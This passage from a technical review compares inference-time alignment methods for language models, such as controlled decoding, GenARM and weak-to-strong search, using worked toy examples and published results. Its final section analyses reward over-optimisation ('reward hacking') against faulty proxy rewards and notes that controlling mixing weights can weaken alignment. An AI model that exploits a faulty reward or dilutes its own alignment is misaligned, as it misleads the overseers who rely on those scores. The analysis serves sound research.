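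The tilted distribution accounts for later guidance. After an initial A, a guided decoder picks a second A four times in five, which raises the mean reward from 0.693 to 1.109. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.193 nats gives 0.916, the exact value after A. After B, guidance makes no difference because both endings have the same reward.

Ignoring this has little effect in the example. Token-wise controlled decoding returns AA 40% of the time, compared with 44.4% under the tilted distribution, and the objective J falls from 0.811 to 0.805. The effect can be much larger when a prefix leads to very uneven outcomes. Suppose one approach receives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, another always receives 5.5, and the reference model is equally likely to start with either. At β = 1, controlled decoding chooses the uneven approach 38% of the time, because its mean reward is lower. The tilted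 distribution gives it a probability of 98%, because later guidance can avoid most of the failures. With strong regularisation (large β), later guidance is weak and the two methods choose each approach with nearly the same probability.

### Completing each candidate first

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, also object that controlled decoding assumes an unaligned model will finish the response. Their method, Transfer-Q, uses an existing aligned model to write the continuations:

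1. Take k candidate next tokens from the aligned model.
2. Let the aligned model finish the response from each candidate.
3. Score each finished response with the reward model.
4. Multiply the aligned model's probability for each candidate by exp(reward/α), normalise and draw one, where α sets the strength of guidance.

In Transfer-Q, the reward model scores only complete responses, so the objection to ARGS does not apply. In the four-response example, an aligned model trained at β = 1 gets a mean reward of 1.109 after A and 0.693 after B, so Transfer-Q correctly ranks A above B.

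Transfer-Q adds this reward to a model that already favours high reward, so its output is more strongly aligned than the tilted distribution at β = 1. With α = 1, the corresponding exact target is the tilted distribution at β = 1/2, which is also the target of logit mixing at λ = 2. The first token is A with probability 0.680 under that target, 0.655 under Transfer-Q and 0.610 under logit mixing. Transfer-Q closes most of the gap between logit mixing and the target by completing the response. The rest of the gap remains because Transfer-Q averages the reward instead of its exponential.

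Available aligned models have often been trained on a different reward (r_old) from the one an operator wants (r_new). For such cases, Chakraborty and colleagues propose an indirect version that reweights completions from the distribution for r_old to stand in for completions from the distribution for r_new. This is possible because two tilted distributions with the same reference model and β differ only by a factor of exp((r_new − r_old)/β), up to a constant.

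In their experiments, Transfer-Q earned up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding, and GPT-4 judged its responses better or equal in up to 67.34% of comparisons. The researchers treat best-of-n as the standard to reach and report that Transfer-Q narrows the gap. However, the completions add a lot of computation. If every completion runs to the full length, a 128-token response with ten candidates per token requires about 81,000 extra tokens, as many as in more than 600 complete responses.

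### Choosing blocks instead of tokens

A decoder can avoid evaluating every token by generating text in blocks. The block-wise version of controlled decoding works as follows:

1. Draw K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the prefix scorer.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest value and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the selected text contains an end marker.

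If M is as long as the whole response, this is best-of-n with n = K. Shorter blocks let an operator show text to the user sooner. They also allow more selection for the same amount of generated text, because each new set of candidates continues from the best block so far. However, selection then depends more on scores for unfinished text. In the four-response example with one-token blocks, the first choice between A and B would be a tie.

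Mudgal and colleagues compared token-wise control, block-wise control, best-of-n and trained policies by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the experiments date from 2023 and used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The tests covered three rewards:

| Goal | Token-wise control | Block-wise control (CD-Q) | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
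| Longer replies | Better than DPO and IPO, a related training method | Level with best-of-n | Level with block-wise control |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Little better than trained policies | Much better than IPO and PPO | Best |
| Summaries | Not reported | Better than IPO | Best |

When the goal was longer replies, block-wise control with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Length is an easy test because the reward contains no noise. The learned scorers were less reliable in dialogue, where they picked the response people preferred in 63% of pairs of complete responses, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training targets. A noisy scorer probably harms token-wise control more than block-wise control, since a single token usually changes a response's expected reward by less than the error in the estimate.

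In dialogue, the trade-off improved with larger blocks, up to 32 tokens, the longest that Mudgal and colleagues tried. Larger blocks also make the method more like best-of-n, so this result does not favour guidance over best-of-n. From the KL figures they report for K = 8, dialogue responses seem to have contained only about two blocks on average, so the decoder made very few decisions about unfinished text.

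Mudgal and colleagues measured KL for best-of-n with an upper-bound formula, which they applied once per block for block-wise control. This puts both methods at a disadvantage because an upper bound can overstate their KL, but they still had the better curves.

The prefix scorer also worked with models it had not been trained for. When the team replaced the reference model with larger PaLM 2 models, block-wise control performed about as well as best-of-n. Block-wise control also combined well with DPO training, as K = 8 on a DPO model gave roughly the same win rate and KL divergence as K = 32 on the original model. In dialogue with K = 4, though, best-of-n on the DPO model worked as well as block-wise control.

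### Spending more of the search on the opening

Block-wise search can draw more candidates for some blocks than for others. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that early blocks matter most. Their method, AdaSearch, keeps the total number of candidates fixed but draws more of them for the early blocks. With 12 candidates in total, for example, it might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 for four successive blocks instead of 3 for each.

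They tested eight language models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 300 prompts from each of four datasets. The comparison was with best-of-30 at an equal computing budget, and GPT-4.1 compared both methods' responses with ordinary samples from the same model. These are the resulting win rates for three of the models:

| Model and method | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Harmful questions | Positive film reviews | School arithmetic |
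|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSearch | 78.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-30 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B, AdaSearch | 80.1% | 90.7% | 84.1% | 77.2% |
| Mistral 7B, best-of-30 | 76.7% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 53.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B, AdaSearch | 77.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% | 19.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B, best-of-30 | 70.7% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 21.7% |

AdaSearch had the higher win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons, all except Pythia on arithmetic. This result is more favourable to block-wise search than that of Mudgal and colleagues in 2023, where best-of-n was ahead in dialogue. However, Mudgal and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence, while Quamar and colleagues compared them at equal compute. At equal compute, block-wise search can achieve a higher win rate by moving further from the reference model.

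AdaSearch's advantage is much smaller in reward scores than in win rates. For DeepSeek-7B on arithmetic, AdaSearch and best-of-30 had the same average reward, 0.31, although their win rates were 42.1% and 29.3%. On harmful questions, their rewards were 0.23 and 0.21. As with speculative rejection, selecting early may favour a style of answer that the judging model rates highly, in addition to raising the reward. The arithmetic win rates also do not measure how many problems each method solved.

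Quamar and colleagues give a statistical reason for concentrating samples on the opening of a response. Extra samples help most where candidates differ most, and on 50 dialogue prompts, the variance of reward scores between candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. But the same study found that partial scores predicted the final score least well in the first block, where the choice of candidate matters most. That may be why a moderate schedule, with each block getting 40% to 60% as many candidates as the one before, worked better than steeper or flatter ones.

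In the dialogue and harmful-question tests, AdaSearch scored unfinished text with a general-purpose reward model fine-tuned on human preferences, much as ARGS does, but only at the end of each block. Its success in these tests suggests that the flaw Rashid and colleagues identified is less serious when the model scores longer pieces of text a few times than when it scores every token.

### How small errors accumulate

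Even a learned value that is nearly right for every prefix can produce a badly wrong distribution over complete responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a language of three equally likely tokens, a, b and c, where a response is acceptable only if it contains no c. The correct decoder picks a and b with equal probability at every step. If the learned value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, and otherwise exact, the decoder picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

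That bias is hard to notice in a short response, but over 1,000 tokens it raises the average number of a's from 500 to 524, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 16. The KL divergence from the correct distribution grows in proportion to length and reaches 1.1 nats at that length. Although no single estimate is off by more than 10%, the decoder applies a new error at each step and never corrects the earlier ones.

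An estimate can also be late. In a second example, the learned value reflects every token except the latest one, so it is the same for all candidates and the decoder samples from the reference model without guidance. Something similar could happen with real text if a scorer detects a false step in an argument only after the next sentence has drawn a conclusion from it. By then, a decoder that only adds tokens can't remove the step.

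In this analysis, length means the number of decisions, and a decision can cover a whole block of tokens. A 512-token response takes 512 decisions when generated token by token, but only 16 in blocks of 32. This could also explain why larger blocks worked better in the experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, if the values at the ends of blocks are no less accurate.

### Going back to correct them

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It uses a learned estimate of E_β, without the logarithm, and proceeds as follows:

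1. Start with an empty response.
2. At each step, do nothing with probability 1/2. (This pause is a technical device that ensures the process settles into a stable distribution.)
3. Otherwise, choose at random between adding a token and deleting the last one. The weight for adding token v is π_ref(v) times the estimate after v, and the weight for deleting is the estimate for the current text.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the response if it is complete, or start again if it isn't.

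The four-response example shows how deletion corrects an error. At β = 1, the true values of E_β are 2.5 after A and 2 after B. If the learned estimate after A were 5, an ordinary guided decoder would start with A 71% of the time instead of 56%.

VGB also moves to A too often. From A, though, the weight for deleting A is 5, while the weights for adding a second token are 2 for AA and 0.5 for AB. So when it moves, it goes back two times in three, compared with half the time if the estimate were correct. The inflated estimate makes the algorithm both enter and leave A more often by the same factor, so the error cancels. In the long run, complete responses appear in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2 : 2, matching the tilted distribution. This cancellation depends on the reward for complete responses being correct.

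The guarantee requires many steps. For a response of H decisions, the algorithm needs on the order of H² steps to settle if the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth. It may then stop on an unfinished response and have to run again, which raises the total to about H³, although a modified version reduces this to H². H² is about 262,000 for 512 single-token decisions and 256 for 16 blocks. Under the weaker assumption that the estimates are accurate only on average, the proven bound rises to H⁵ steps and the guarantee is weaker.

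In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues saved time by stopping as soon as the algorithm reached a complete response, which gives up the exact guarantee. In the example with the doubled estimate, the first complete response would start with A 62.5% of the time, so the shortcut removes a little over half of the error.

The experiments used small tasks with clear rules. On the three-token language, with a value function learned from data, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than ordinary guidance, and its advantage grew with length. On strings of balanced brackets, no setting of block-wise best-of-n with a comparable number of model queries beat VGB's combination of accuracy and variety. In a third task, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct spread of lengths better than ordinary guidance, with an error of 69.8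 against 92.2, but was no better at matching the mix of data types. None of these tasks used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the benefit for open-ended chat is unknown.

Backtracking may be unnecessary if the learned values are consistent. In the example, an estimate of 5 after A is inconsistent with the correct values of 4 and 1 for AA and AB, which average 2.5. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate when the estimates are the exact values for some reward, even the wrong one. A network trained to predict values directly won't necessarily satisfy this condition, but values derived from the ratio between two language models always do. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such implicit values have seemed to work better for token-by-token guidance.

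## When do reward guidance and logit mixing become the same thing?

Reward-guided decoding becomes logit mixing when its token reward is the log-ratio between an aligned model and its reference model. The general guided rule adds w times an estimate to the log-probability of each candidate token v. With the log-ratio as the estimate, and leaving the text so far out of the notation, the score is

score(v) = log π_ref(v) + w · ( log π_al(v) − log π_ref(v) )

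This is DeRa's rule with λ = w, so applying softmax to these scores gives exactly the same probabilities as mixing the two models' logits.

The same pair of models can supply either logits to mix or a reward for ranking text, and the two uses can lead to different answers.

### The reward inside a pair of models

As the derivation of DeRa showed, the log-ratio of a perfectly aligned model is r/β minus log Z(x), where log Z(x) is constant for each prompt. In the four-response example at β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.575 for AA, −0.118 for BA and BB, and −0.811 for AB. Each value is the true reward minus 0.811, so best-of-n picks the same response whether it ranks by the log-ratio or the true reward.

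Any aligned model is the exact optimum for its own log-ratio reward, however badly it was trained, because multiplying π_ref by π_al/π_ref gives π_al. So any pair of models defines a reward, but how closely that reward matches people's preferences depends on the training.

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so an unfinished response can be scored by its partial sum. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that for an exactly optimal model, this partial sum multiplied by β equals the value of the prefix minus the value of the prompt alone. In the example, the partial sum is 0.105 after A and −0.118 after B, which equal the exact prefix values, 0.916 and 0.693, minus the prompt's value, 0.811.

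Controlled decoding and PARGS gave A and B equal scores. The log-ratio correctly scores A higher because the aligned model's probability for A already reflects how strongly the model favours AA later. Developers get these prefix values without training a separate scorer, but the values are exact only for the regularisation strength used in training. Raising w above 1 reintroduces the token-level error of logit mixing.

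### GenARM: a guide trained for the purpose

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a token-level reward model instead of reusing an aligned model. Their reward for a response is the log-probability that a language model π_r gives it:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text before token t. They train π_r with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred responses get a higher total than rejected ones after multiplication by a constant β_r. This is the DPO loss with the reference model's terms removed. To generate text, they multiply two next-token distributions and normalise the result:

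next-token probability ∝ π_base(v) · π_r(v)^(1/β)

GenARM samples from the logits h_base + h_r/β, where h_r are the logits of its reward model π_r. DeRa instead adds λ(h_al − h_ref), the scaled difference between the aligned and reference models' logits. GenARM does not subtract the reference model's logits because π_r is supposed to represent the reward alone.

Using an ordinary aligned model as π_r would therefore be a mistake. An aligned model is roughly π_ref · exp(r/β), so multiplying it by the base model π_ref would count the base model's probabilities twice and make common phrases too likely.

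Xu and colleagues trained one guide on preferences about harmlessness and looked at its token rewards for two answers about dealing with people who disagree with you. The guide gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel".

### What the expressiveness theorem covers

A sum of log-probabilities looks like a restrictive form for a reward, since it can never be positive. Xu and colleagues prove that it loses nothing at the level of whole responses. For any reward r, they define

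π_r(y|x) = exp r(x, y) / Σ_z exp r(x, z)

The logarithm of this distribution is r minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting that constant changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the tilted distribution. In the four-response example, π_r equals the tilted distribution at β = 1.

The proof requires the sum over all responses to be finite, which is true whenever responses have a maximum length. It shows that a suitable π_r exists but doesn't show that training finds it. The exact π_r would give a garbled string the same probability as a fluent one with the same reward. In practice, training starts from a fine-tuned language model that already prefers fluent text, and the loss only compares responses from the preference data. The trained guide therefore probably keeps much of that preference, and the product counts it twice to some extent.

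The token rule is still an approximation because GenARM, like DeRa, normalises at every token. The resulting error does not show up in the four-response example at β = 1 because the reference model there is uniform.

Suppose instead that the base model still starts with A half the time but follows A with a second A only one time in ten. The average of exp(r) is then 1.3 after A and 2 after B, so the tilted distribution starts with A 39% of the time. The guide π_r still gives A a probability of 5/9, so GenARM raises the probability of starting with A from 50% to 56% instead of lowering it.

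The error arises because π_r's prediction of an opening's value doesn't depend on which model will write the rest. Xu and colleagues regard this independence as an advantage over DPO, since developers can train one guide and use it with several base models. They also interpret log π_r as the solution to a problem whose objective favors both high return and variety. That objective doesn't include a base model, so all continuations count as equally natural. A guide should therefore work best when the base model's likely continuations after each candidate token are about equally good.

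### How GenARM performed

The main comparison used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, as the base model. The researchers trained GenARM's guide and a DPO model from the same starting point for one epoch each. GPT-4 then compared responses to 300 prompts, with each response limited to 128 tokens. The table shows results against the DPO model and generation times on one GPU for a 7B base model and a 7B reward model. CARDS builds a response from short segments and uses a reward model to choose among repeated attempts at each one.

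| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 7.74 s |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 130.53 s |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 87.09 s |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 7.28 s |

With ties counted as half a win, GenARM scored 51.4% against DPO. With 300 prompts, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the difference from 50% is within sampling error. GenARM's advantage over the other guided methods is much clearer. It won 65.3% of the time against ARGS, 66.2% against Transfer-Q and 54.7% against CARDS.

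The speed comes from running each model once per token, whereas Transfer-Q generates a continuation for every candidate. Training the guide took 12,162 seconds, about 4% longer than training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

Some of the authors' choices of baselines favour GenARM. To save time, they had Transfer-Q generate only 20 tokens beyond each candidate, so its reward model still scored unfinished text, which Transfer-Q was designed to avoid. They also left best-of-n out of this test, although best-of-10 did far better than every guided method in the dialogue experiment by Rashid and colleagues.

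GenARM's comparison with DPO also used different regularisation strengths. Its guide was trained with β_r = 0.05 and applied at full weight, which corresponds to β = 0.05 on the scale of the preference data, while the DPO model used β = 0.1.

Best-of-n does appear in a second experiment, where a 7B guide steered Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared each method's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 instructions with those of the unguided 7B model. GenARM beat best-of-16 at all three sizes. It also beat DPO at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B, and recovered more than 70% of the gap between the base model and the DPO model at 70B. DPO required training at each size, while GenARM used the same 7B guide for all three.

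The ranking changed when the opponent was GPT-4. Best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than GenARM and even the 70B DPO model. This measure adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. GenARM was still ahead of best-of-16 on the unadjusted win rate, but the share of the 70B gap it recovered fell to about 60% with the length adjustment and 50% without it.

Xu and colleagues attribute best-of-n's result to its answers being much shorter than GPT-4's. They give more weight to direct comparisons, which GenARM won at every size. The evidence supports a modest quality advantage for GenARM, but that advantage depends on how the judge treats length. The evidence also does not isolate the effect of the decoding method, because best-of-16 used a conventional reward model and GenARM used its own token-level one.

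ARGS produced gibberish on these longer answers at its usual reward weight of 1.5, so the team reduced the weight to 0.4, the largest value that avoided this.

*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same product rule to models that answer questions about images. A 1.5B guide was trained to prefer answers that combined details from several altered versions of an image. The guide reduced the number of claims that the image did not support. Training it took 0.4 hours, compared with about seven hours for two methods that trained the 7B model itself. When the guide and the base model use different tokenisers, the method converts only the guide's most likely tokens. The abstract describes the guidance as a log-ratio, but the paper's decoding formula is GenARM's product, with no reference model to subtract.

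### Searching with the log-ratio instead of mixing it

Emulated fine-tuning adds the log-ratio of a small tuned and untuned pair to a large model's logits. Weak-to-strong search, the method of Zhou and colleagues, leaves the large model's probabilities alone and uses the same log-ratio to choose among the pieces of text it writes:

1. Start with W copies of the empty response.
2. From each copy, draw K continuations of L tokens from the large model.
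3. Score all W × K candidates by the small pair's log-ratio for the whole text so far.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores and return to step 2 until they are complete.
5. Return the complete response with the highest log-ratio.

With W = 1, this is block-wise controlled decoding with the log-ratio in place of a learned prefix scorer. Best-of-n's limit of log n nats on the shift then applies to each chunk separately, so choosing among 16 candidates for each of ten chunks allows a shift of up to 27.7 nats, compared with 2.8 nats for best-of-16.

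This stronger selection is not always efficient. In the four-response example with one-token chunks, W = 1 and K = 2, the search returns AA 56% of the time, compared with 44% for best-of-2. It also returns AB, the worst response, 19% of the time instead of 6%, because it can choose A and then draw B twice. The two methods have the same mean reward and win rate, but the search moves further from the reference model (0.229 nats against 0.158). The log-ratio's score for A assumes that a well-aligned model will finish the response, which is only partly true of a search with two candidates per step.

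The first experiments used preferences generated by a known "gold" reward, so the researchers could measure success directly. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on these preferences and used it to steer four larger models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts per task. The search used W = K = 4 and five-token chunks, and best-of-n used 16 candidates.

Weak-to-strong search was clearly best at summarising Reddit posts. Emulated fine-tuning was better at continuing film reviews positively on the models that shared GPT-2's vocabulary, provided the researchers chose the best of five weights for the log-ratio. That weight was 4, a strong extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small wording changes, such as replacing "hate" with "love", are enough to make a review positive, while a good summary requires choices about longer passages.

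The best search settings also differed between the tasks. For reviews, keeping only one candidate and drawing 16 continuations from it worked best. For summaries, it was better to keep eight candidates and draw two continuations from each, probably because an opening that looks worse can lead to a better summary.

A second set of experiments used existing 7B models to steer larger chat models on AlpacaEval 2. These are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with Zephyr-7B and its untuned version as the small pair:

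| Large model | Unguided | Emulated fine-tuning | Best-of-n | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | not applicable | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | not applicable | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | not applicable | 19.6% | 20.1% |

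Zephyr-7B improved stronger models even though it scored only 13.2% on its own. The log-ratio needs to capture only what preference training changed, not the small model's overall ability. Selection may have worked better than mixing in these experiments because the large models generated all the text, whereas adding the small pair's shift to a large model's logits can also bring in the small model's weaknesses.

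The search and emulated fine-tuning were not compared at equal compute. The search sampled 16 continuations at a time for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others, while emulated fine-tuning generated a single response. A fairer test would generate several responses by emulated fine-tuning and select the best one. Best-of-n, which used the same number of candidates as the search, achieved about half to nearly 90% of the search's gain over the unguided model, depending on the model. Much of the gain therefore came from ranking by the log-ratio, and the rest came from ranking during generation.

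GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is a black-box model, so outsiders can request text from it but cannot change its weights. Weak-to-strong search can still steer it because the small models only need to read the text, which they convert to their own tokens. Each request makes the provider process the earlier text again, so the researchers used long chunks of 100 tokens.

The search improved the win rate by 4.1 points with Zephyr guidance and 3.8 points with a Tulu 2 pair, which suggests that the log-ratio can guide a black-box model. It beat best-of-4 by only 0.5 and 1.2 points, respectively. A win rate near 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these leads are too small to show that searching in chunks is better than ranking complete answers.

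### Taking the log-ratio to its limit

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* ranks tokens by the log-ratio alone instead of adding it to a base model's scores. At each step, it keeps the tokens whose probability under the aligned model is at least a fraction α of the most likely token's, then picks the one with the highest π_al/π_ref. Without this filter, the method is the limit of logit mixing as λ goes to infinity, since the log-ratio then outweighs the base model's scores.

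In the earlier three-token example, the stray number has by far the highest ratio. But with α = 0.1, the filter removes it because its probability of 1.3% is less than a tenth of the full stop's 72.1%, so the decoder picks the full stop.

The paper argues that even a perfectly aligned model can give a worse response a higher probability if the reference model makes that response much more likely. Ranking by the ratio removes this bias, but also the KL penalty in the original objective. In the four-response example, the method always returns AA, which has the highest reward and an objective value J of zero. The method therefore selects for high reward among plausible tokens rather than sampling from the tilted distribution.

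The main experiment covered six preference datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each DPO model on 10% of the preference data and scored the responses with a separate reward model trained on much more data. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of dataset and model.

One of the baselines is a logit-mixing method. The paper calls it emulated fine-tuning, but it has the form of DeRa because it uses the same reference model as both the base and the model whose logits it subtracts. Alignment-aware decoding won between 52% and 89% of comparisons with it.

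Two smaller tests used other judges. GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from openly available OLMo 2 models, and 40 people made 502 comparisons of answers from a 3B Llama model. The table shows how often each judge preferred alignment-aware decoding.

| Compared with | GPT-4 Turbo, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo, 13B | People, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, most likely tokens | 91.6% | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| DPO model, most likely tokens | 71.5% | 75.2% | 58.7% |
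| Best-of-2 from the DPO model | 64.6% | 65.2% | 73.5% |
| Logit mixing | 58.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |

People ranked alignment-aware decoding first, but they ranked the other methods differently than the reward model did. For the same 3B model and dataset, the reward model scored logit mixing and best-of-2 above the plain DPO model. People ranked the plain DPO model above both and put best-of-2 last, below the reference model. The average rewards in the main experiment are therefore only a rough guide to what people prefer.

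The advantage also shrank when the researchers updated all of the DPO model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones. Logit mixing then achieved a higher reward in three of twelve combinations. The researchers suggest that more thorough training leaves less for the decoder to improve.

Results with models trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning method, were mixed. The log-ratio identity describes an ideal model, and these models fell short of it. If PPO had reached the tilted distribution, its log-ratio would have been as good a reward as DPO's.

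The log-ratio worked best when the models differed only in preference training. Replacing the 8B reference model with an ordinary 1B or 3B chat model reduced the average reward on one dataset from 5.9 to 2.8 and 2.5. Searching more thoroughly for responses with a high log-ratio, by keeping several candidates at each step instead of one, also made answers worse, and scores fell rapidly as the number of candidates rose. Ignoring the log-ratio wherever the next token was already nearly certain prevented this.

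### Do log-ratio rewards generalise worse?

Developers can train a conventional (explicit) reward model and a log-ratio reward from the same language model, with the same data and loss. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the two fit the training data about equally well, but the log-ratio reward was less accurate at picking the preferred answer on new kinds of data. Across five such settings, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

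Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject one proposed explanation, which is that a log-ratio reward is harder to learn because the model might have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. That explanation relies on the fact that raising a response's reward also raises its probability. They prove that a log-ratio reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ/β = 5, a model that was right once in a trillion attempts could learn to tell correct from incorrect answers perfectly and still be right at most 148 times in a trillion.

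The test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The log-ratio reward distinguished valid from invalid routes in unseen networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The language model used to compute the log-ratio reward generated no valid routes.

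In this result, the model pair was better suited to ranking routes than to generating them. The log-ratio could have ranked routes from a more capable model almost perfectly, but sampling from the aligned model itself, which is logit mixing at λ = 1, produced no valid routes.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker generalisation to sensitivity to wording. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so making "Yes" a more likely opening takes probability from other openings. "Sure" may then become less likely than it was under the reference model and receive a negative log-ratio, even though it means the same thing. An explicit model is less vulnerable because it scores an internal representation, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

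In a controlled test, both kinds of reward were trained on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then tested on paraphrases of all eight. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The log-ratio rewards were right about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so training had reversed their rankings of the paraphrases.

The difference was less extreme with realistic data. The team trained both kinds of reward from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Explicit reward models were generally more accurate on its test set, including when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, although both kinds lost accuracy on the altered answers. Log-ratio rewards did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which were new to both. Their weakness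 is therefore specific to changes in wording and does not extend to unfamiliar data in general.

This weakness probably matters less for logit mixing than for search. A decoder that mixes logits can choose the wording that the aligned model learned to prefer, whereas weak-to-strong search has to score whatever wording the large model produces, which may differ from the small pair's training data. The search method's gains on Llama 3 show that the log-ratio is still useful there. However, the best-of-n baseline in those experiments also ranked by the log-ratio, so the experiments do not show whether an explicit reward model would have done better.

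GenARM's guide probably has the same weakness. Its loss omits the reference model that DPO uses, but that model is fixed during DPO training, so omitting it does not change how raising one token's probability lowers another's.

Razin and colleagues measured accuracy only on complete responses, which favors explicit models because they were trained on complete responses. Rashid and colleagues proved that an explicit model's scores can be arbitrary on unfinished text, where the log-ratio's scores are at least consistent from one token to the next.

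## What happens when the reward or the aligned model is wrong?

Every method in this comparison relies on an estimate of what people prefer, either a reward model's score or the difference between an aligned model and its reference. That estimate is a proxy for the true reward, so all of them risk over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many responses is likely to be one the reward model overrates.

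Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxies with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Khalaf and colleagues use the same design.

### A faulty reward in the four-response example

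Suppose the reward model scores AA, AB and BA correctly but gives BB a score of ln 8 ≈ 2.079 instead of ln 2. BB then has the highest score, although AA is still the best response. For logit mixing, suppose developers trained the aligned model perfectly on these faulty scores at β = 1.

| Method | Mean score from the faulty reward model | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.040 | 0.693 |
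| Best-of-2 | 1.473 | 0.866 |
| Best-of-3 | 1.690 | 0.888 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.040 | 0.732 |
| Guidance or mixing, w or λ = 0.5 | 1.330 | 0.789 |
| Guidance or mixing, w or λ = 1 | 1.571 | 0.832 |
| Guidance or mixing, w or λ = 2 | 1.859 | 0.815 |
| Guidance or mixing, w or λ = 5 | 2.057 | 0.714 |

Token-wise controlled decoding and logit mixing share rows because, with these scores, both sample exactly from the tilted distribution for the faulty reward. As n, w or λ increases, the faulty score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at n = 3 or at a weight of about 1.27. It then falls towards the reference model's average because the methods eventually return BB almost every time.

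An operator can therefore limit the damage by keeping n, w or λ low. Logit mixing uses no reward model at decoding time, but it inherits any errors the aligned model learned from a faulty reward model, and λ above 1 amplifies them. In the example, BB is twice as likely as AA at λ = 1, four times as likely at λ = 2 and 32 times as likely at λ = 5. This amplification probably also explains the word-for-word copying that DeRa produced at λ = 5.

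If a reward model is faulty, an operator can replace it and keep the same generator. In logit mixing, the fault is in the aligned model's parameters, and lowering the mixing weight λ reduces the useful effects of training along with the harmful ones. Anyone who controls the mixing weights can therefore weaken a model's alignment.

### Coverage

Best-of-n can only return responses that the reference model generates, so its results depend on coverage, which is how much probability the reference model gives to good responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage against an ideal method π° that an operator would like to match:

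C = average of π°(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses y drawn from π°

A smaller C means better coverage. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, and π° returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, then C = 1/p. For example, if the reference model is right 1% of the time, C = 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the reward model do more harm when coverage is poor, even with unlimited computing power. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference model, and let C be the coverage coefficient, which is larger when coverage is worse. For any method that samples responses and scores them, there is a case in which its mean true reward falls short of the ideal by at least √C · ε/4. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this minimum shortfall is 0.025. It arises because a low average error still allows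 large errors on rare responses, which a method has to favour to match the ideal.

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model, a limit that logit mixing and token-by-token guidance do not have. A small n therefore protects against rare responses that the reward model overrates.

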